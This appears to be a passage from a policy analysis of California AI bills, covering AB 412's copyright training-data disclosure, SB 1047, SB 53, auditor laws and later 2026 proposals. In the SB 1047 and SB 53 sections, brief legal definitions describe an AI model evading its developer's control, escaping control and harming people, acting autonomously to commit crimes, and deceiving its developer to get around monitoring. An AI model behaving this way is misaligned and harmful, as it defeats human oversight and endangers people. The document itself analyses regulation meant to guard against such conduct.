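In a letter of 1 June, EFF (2026) called the bill's central task "fundamentally unworkable". Nobody can run mass automated searches of the Copyright Office's records. People register photographs and magazines in groups, with little information about each item, and may register a work after a developer has checked the records. The photo-sharing site Flickr may host both registered and unregistered pictures.

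These were good objections to the catalogue, and the June amendments addressed most of them. Under the final text, an owner making a request had to supply the registration number, so the developer no longer had to work out which of its millions of files were registered. EFF still opposed the bill at the Judiciary hearing.

The developer still had to find the work in its data. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who makes tools that protect artists from AI, testified that this was routine. He said the original method for finding near-identical files dates from 1993 and storage companies such as Dell sell products based on the idea. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that no single system works for text, images, audio, video and code. He added that fingerprint matching that is loose enough to catch altered copies will sometimes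 flag the wrong work, while stricter matching will miss real copies.

Both witnesses were probably right, but Eisgrau's point matters less under a law that required a reasonable search than under one that required a perfect list. The coalition also pointed out that developers clean, convert and break up data before training, so a fingerprint of the original file may not match the processed data. A developer could often solve this by putting the owner's work through the same steps.

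That assumes the developer has the owner's work. The final text barred developers from requiring a copy "in a form suitable for training". The rule makes sense, since an artist who fears that a company has taken her drawings won't want to send it clean copies. But Zhao's methods compare one file with another, so they can't work from a registration number alone.

This hardly matters for a well-known novel, because the developer can search for the title or buy the book. It matters much more for an obscure illustration. Developers can search the Copyright Office's online catalogue by title, name or number, but they can't find out that way what a drawing called "Untitled 4" looks like. The problem can be worse for software, because companies can register proprietary code without revealing it to the public, as Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026),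 a reprint of an EFF post, notes.

The bill would have let developers get around this problem by asking for additional information "reasonably necessary" to comply, which could include a fingerprint that the owner had made herself. But the June amendments had removed the duty to publish the details that owners would need to make compatible fingerprints. Developers might also have asked for a small, watermarked image, although an artist could argue that even this was suitable for training. Developers could have solved the problem easily if they wanted to help, but they could also have just searched for a title, found nothing and said so. This would have been worst for the obscure artists whom Bauer-Kahan most wanted to help.

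### Small companies

EFF also argued that big companies could afford to comply while independent developers could not. The May version covered anyone who made a generative model available to Californians. The June amendments limited this to models for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use", which excluded some hobby projects. A programmer who gives away a model that businesses can download may still have been covered, since it is easy to foresee that businesses will use it.

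The bill had no exemption specifically for small companies. But a start-up that adapted someone else's model would have had to search only its own records, which might not be extensive. Its costs would have depended mainly on how many requests it received.

The opponents' example of a struggling start-up was poor. Chudi Iregbulem, who runs a three-person music app called Beatmatch, told the Senate privacy committee that he would have to document every song his users played, find the owners and notify them all within 30 days. But Bauer-Kahan had just agreed to remove the duty to document works, and the bill never required developers to contact owners who hadn't asked. AB 412 also applied only to generative AI, so it may not have covered his app, which he said learns users' tastes and recommends music and events.

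### Trade secrets and duplication

The coalition said the bill would expose proprietary information. Companies do guard the make-up of their training data, and the May version gave them more cause for concern because it involved publishing fingerprint details. Under the final text, copyright owners would have learned only about their own works, though a large publisher could still have found out a lot by asking about its whole catalogue.

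The claim that AB 2013 made the bill unnecessary is weak. An illustrator who reads in a summary that a dataset includes copyrighted images still does not know whether it includes hers. Eisgrau argued that artists now have other ways to protect themselves, such as blocking the scrapers that collect data from websites or using Zhao's tools, Glaze and Nightshade. Zhao himself said those tools protect only visual artists, and only against specific kinds of misuse. *Standing strong* (2026), an essay by one of the bill's supporters, quotes the operator of a games website who says that scrapers get past his security and overwhelm the site. Artists also cannot use any of these defences to find out what a company has already collected.

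### Federal copyright law

Opponents also argued that federal law preempts AB 412, meaning that it overrides the bill. The Copyright Act expressly preempts a state law if the law meets both parts of a test:

1. It concerns works of a kind that federal copyright covers.
2. It creates rights equivalent to the exclusive rights of a copyright owner, such as the right to copy or distribute a work.

The Judiciary Committee's staff thought AB 412 probably met the first condition but not the second. The bill gave owners only a right to information, and did not let them stop a company from training on their works or demand payment for it. The staff's argument is stronger than the one in EFF's letter, which described the subject matter of copyright as exclusively federal and left out the second condition.

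Implied preemption is harder to judge. Courts can strike down a state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal one, even if Congress never expressly barred such laws. The Copyright Act already lets owners subpoena information before a lawsuit in certain situations, and opponents argued that a state system for getting more information would conflict with it. The staff noted that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has no clear test for such conflicts under the Act, and they did not predict the result.

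Eisgrau also objected on First Amendment grounds that the state would be compelling companies to speak. A challenge to AB 2013 may show how much disclosure California can require. Elon Musk's xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to block the state from enforcing that law against it, and Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

### The fair-use rulings

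Opponents wanted the legislature to wait while courts decided whether training is fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. Three trial-court rulings from 2025 dominated the debate. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over nearly 500,000 works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge ruled for the company, mainly because the authors who sued had no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would harm the market for theirs. He expected that authors with better evidence would often win. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a Delaware judge rejected the fair-use defence of a start-up that had used a rival's material to build a legal search tool that did not use generative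 AI. As of June 2026, the court had not approved the Anthropic settlement and the Ross case was on appeal.

These rulings don't make a strong case for waiting. The results depended on the facts, including how the company got the works and how its product affected the market for them, and an artist can't assess those facts without knowing whether the company used her work. But AB 412 would have given her only part of the information she needed, because it did not require developers to disclose where they got their copies. Anthropic had to settle because of where it got its books.

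EFF answered that uncertainty about training data had not kept owners out of court, since more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies were already under way. But that count doesn't show how many other owners were deterred by the cost of suing.

### How the bill died

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45–16 on 12 May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan then cancelled its first Senate hearing, set for July, and held the bill over to 2026. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025), Mullin called the delay a victory for innovation. In December 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee and her Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held a joint hearing at Stanford (*Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan said the 2026 amendments grew out of that work.

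They seem to have helped. The Senate privacy committee approved the bill 6–2 on 8 June 2026, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 on 23 June. The Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on 3 August and held it there on 13 August. The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) records the decision without a reason.

The bill probably didn't fail because of its cost to the state. The legislature's lawyers had marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee, and copyright owners rather than a state agency would have enforced it. The two-year session ended in November 2026, so reviving the idea will require a new bill.

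## Her committee's work on frontier AI safety: SB 1047, SB 53 and outside audits

Bauer-Kahan's committee also handled two bills by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The committee amended both bills to make developers hire outside auditors, but neither requirement became law.

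### Which models SB 1047 covered

The committee heard SB 1047 on 18 June 2024. Under the text in the Privacy committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a "covered model" was either of the following:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

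The staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill would have covered no known model. A new model had to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds to be covered, so one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $80 million would have been exempt, however dangerous it was.

"Critical harm" meant any of these:

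- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The staff's wording excluded harm from information that was publicly accessible anyway. Wiener's earlier text was broader, excluding any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The staff pointed out that this might excuse a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people without it. They admitted that their replacement was also imperfect, because the public information might itself have come from another advanced model.

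Before training a covered model, a developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

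### The amendments of June 2024

The committee removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training began, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to find out what it can do. Deleting the exemption removed that problem, but it also made every developer of a covered model follow the full rules. Some of the difficulty remained, because the safety protocol still had to give "reasonable assurance", before training, that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

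The committee also let a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, change the computing thresholds from 2027. The staff were especially worried about the fine-tuning threshold. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power needed for a new covered model. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold.

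Because the division would now help decide who had to comply, the committee placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint the other two.

Of the committee's changes, the one on audits has had the longest later history. Under Wiener's text, the division would have set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. The committee made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited third-party auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

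### How heavy was the burden?

The staff wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", that the $100 million threshold protected start-ups, and that open-source developers only needed to be able to shut down copies they controlled. They added that the bill created no state licensing regime.

The point about start-ups is mostly right. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the opponents' first witness, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, conceded that the bill would not cover its current model. He feared that the company might one day spend $100 million on training, and that restrictions on big models would hurt the small companies that build on them. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, told the committee that safety testing took weeks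 and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

The reassurance to open-source developers is weaker. The bill did not require them to shut down other people's copies, but it did require them to take reasonable steps before release to stop modified copies from causing critical harm. That duty is demanding for anyone who publishes model weights if a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. It was the strongest part of the Chamber's complaint that the bill made developers liable for what others did with their models. Wiener replied that people could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law. But he confirmed that SB 1047 would leave those lawsuits available, so the bill could only add to a developer's legal risk.

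The claim about licensing is also doubtful. From 2028, it would have been illegal to release a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. Private auditors would have decided whether to issue the certificate, but for the developer this would have been close to needing a licence.

Bauer-Kahan defended the bill on narrower grounds than her staff did. They called it a strong framework for a world in which humans might lose control of AI and become extinct, borrowing the words of an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. She focused on the listed harms and said nobody had objected to her about that definition. The question for her was whether "we wait until the harm exists", as the law usually does, or try to prevent it. Many of the companies already did risk assessments, and she thought requiring them was "not too much to ask when we're talking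 about catastrophic harms". She declined to call the bill "light touch", as Wiener had, and called it "reasonable" instead.

She also asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act objected to a bill she believed demanded less. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's lobbyist, said the Chamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the Act. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the short notice. The committee approved the bill 8–0, including her vote, according to the Privacy committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). Three members did not vote, including the Republican vice-chair, Joe Patterson, who had said he needed more time to hear from the people affected.

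### Newsom's veto

Much of the committee's work remained in the bill that reached Newsom. The final version kept the Board of Frontier Models and let the board update the bill's scope by regulation and set auditing standards. It still required developers to hire a third-party auditor to check their compliance.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Privacy committee's September 2025 staff paper *SB 53*, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

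The committee's amendments had partly answered the first objection, since the regulator could lower the computing threshold. But the regulator could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted. The cost threshold protected start-ups, but it also made Newsom's criticism hard to answer. His criticism is strange in hindsight, because the law he signed a year later also covers only large models and places its main duties on rich companies.

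### SB 53 and the rules that companies write themselves

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations. The bill required large developers to publish their safety protocols, follow them and report serious incidents to the state, but it set no safety standard of its own.

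At the hearing on 16 July 2025, Bauer-Kahan presented this as an answer to companies that say they know their products best. "They will be defining their own safety protocols," she said, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The companies would then have to publish and follow those protocols.

Her staff were less willing to trust the companies, and their July paper for the Privacy committee, *SB 53* (2025), compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener therefore agreed to annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. A summary would go to the attorney general. Developers would still have written their own protocols, so a company with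 a clear but undemanding one could have passed.

The committee's other changes required developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous, say whether they could shut it down, and report imminent threats within 24 hours. The changes also limited the bill to developers with both more than $100 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The staff presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts about relying on computing power. But the group's report had also warned against thresholds based on the developer rather than the model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Trade groups later used this passage to argue against the bill.

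Daylami said the Chamber was "heavily concerned" about the audits and corrected the staff, who had cited New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, as a precedent for mandatory audits. She said the version the legislature passed had no such requirement. The staff's September paper still compared the two bills but no longer listed audits as a difference.

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported a 9–0 vote. The committee's later paper gives 10–0, probably because Bauer-Kahan kept the roll open for absent members.

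### What the signed law requires

Wiener then negotiated with the industry and Newsom's administration. The resulting amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because they came on the Assembly floor, the bill had to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee, which approved it 12–1 on 11 September 2025. The Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day, according to the California Legislature (2025), and Newsom signed it later that month.

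The law defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

All frontier developers must:

- publish a short report when they release a model, covering matters such as its intended uses;
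- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

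"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

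The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than it was in July. July's text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but the current definition does not. A model that escapes control and kills one person still counts, even though one death is far short of a catastrophe. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

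The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The Chamber still considered that excessive for a possible paperwork error. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that competition might otherwise lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

At the September hearing, the Republican vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether bad actors would obey the law. Bauer-Kahan agreed that they would not identify themselves but pointed to its whistleblower protections, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She expected people inside the companies to come forward. The final text, however, protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks. The staff noted that it had dropped contractors, so outside testers and auditors have no protection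 under it. Bauer-Kahan also praised CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, as the one part of Wiener's work that everyone should support.

### Should audits be mandatory?

| Stage | Outside audit |
|---|---|
| **SB 1047 before June 2024** | Optional accreditation for auditors |
| **SB 1047 after the committee's amendments** | A certificate before use or release, from 2028 |
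| **SB 1047 as vetoed** | An auditor checks compliance with the bill |
| **SB 53 in July 2025** | An annual check that the developer follows its own protocol, from 2030 |
| **SB 53 as signed** | No audit, but large developers must explain how they use outside assessors |
| **AB 1405 and SB 813, signed in September 2026** | Rules for auditors and verification organisations |

The best argument for mandatory audits is that, under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules only if somebody notices the violation. Without an auditor, the attorney general depends on the company's reports, on employees willing to speak up, and on outsiders who usually see only released models. A company that skipped a promised test on an internal model might well get away with it. Voluntary audits are a poor solution because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to commission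 one, and careful companies pay a cost their rivals avoid. The staff added that a legal requirement would create demand for auditors and so help the auditing industry grow.

The best argument against outside audits is that nobody may yet know how to do them well. Commenters on the working group's draft complained that the auditing industry is immature, standards are missing and auditors have poor access to the models. If the law requires audits anyway, auditors who depend on the companies for fees may just tick boxes. The public could also mistake a clean audit for evidence that a model is safe, when the auditor has only confirmed that the company followed its own rules.

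Daylami gave a different and much less persuasive reason, that nobody understands the technology better than its developers. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how to build a model. The objection is stronger against SB 1047's certificate, which would have required auditors to judge whether safeguards were reasonable and whether an unreasonable risk remained. The July version of SB 53 would have required an easier audit and allowed more than four years to prepare for it, so its audit requirement was more defensible.

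### The auditor laws of 2026

Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 version would have had auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state law.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, deals with independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI. The version before Bauer-Kahan's committee in July concerned a state commission on AI standards and safety (Privacy committee, *SB 813*, 2026). *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reports that the bills' authors said the bills would set standards for third-party assessments of AI systems and models.

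AB 1405 regulates auditors to address the worry that some are too close to their clients, but it does not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer. Verification under SB 813 also seems to be voluntary, since lawmakers were still trying to put auditors into the major AI companies three months later. AB 1405 should make a later law requiring audits easier to introduce, because the state will already have a list of auditors and rules for them.

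### The October 2026 hearing and the bills that followed

Bauer-Kahan's committee returned to frontier models in August 2026 at a joint hearing with the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity. The background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described how AI helps defenders find and fix software flaws but lets attackers exploit them at "unprecedented speed".

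On 27 October, lawmakers questioned AI company executives and outside experts at an oversight hearing on SB 53. They called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards and regulations (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator wanted to slow AI development. A package introduced on 7 December would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would go much further than SB 53, which only requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans.

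California is also considering mandatory outside checks again. The Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.
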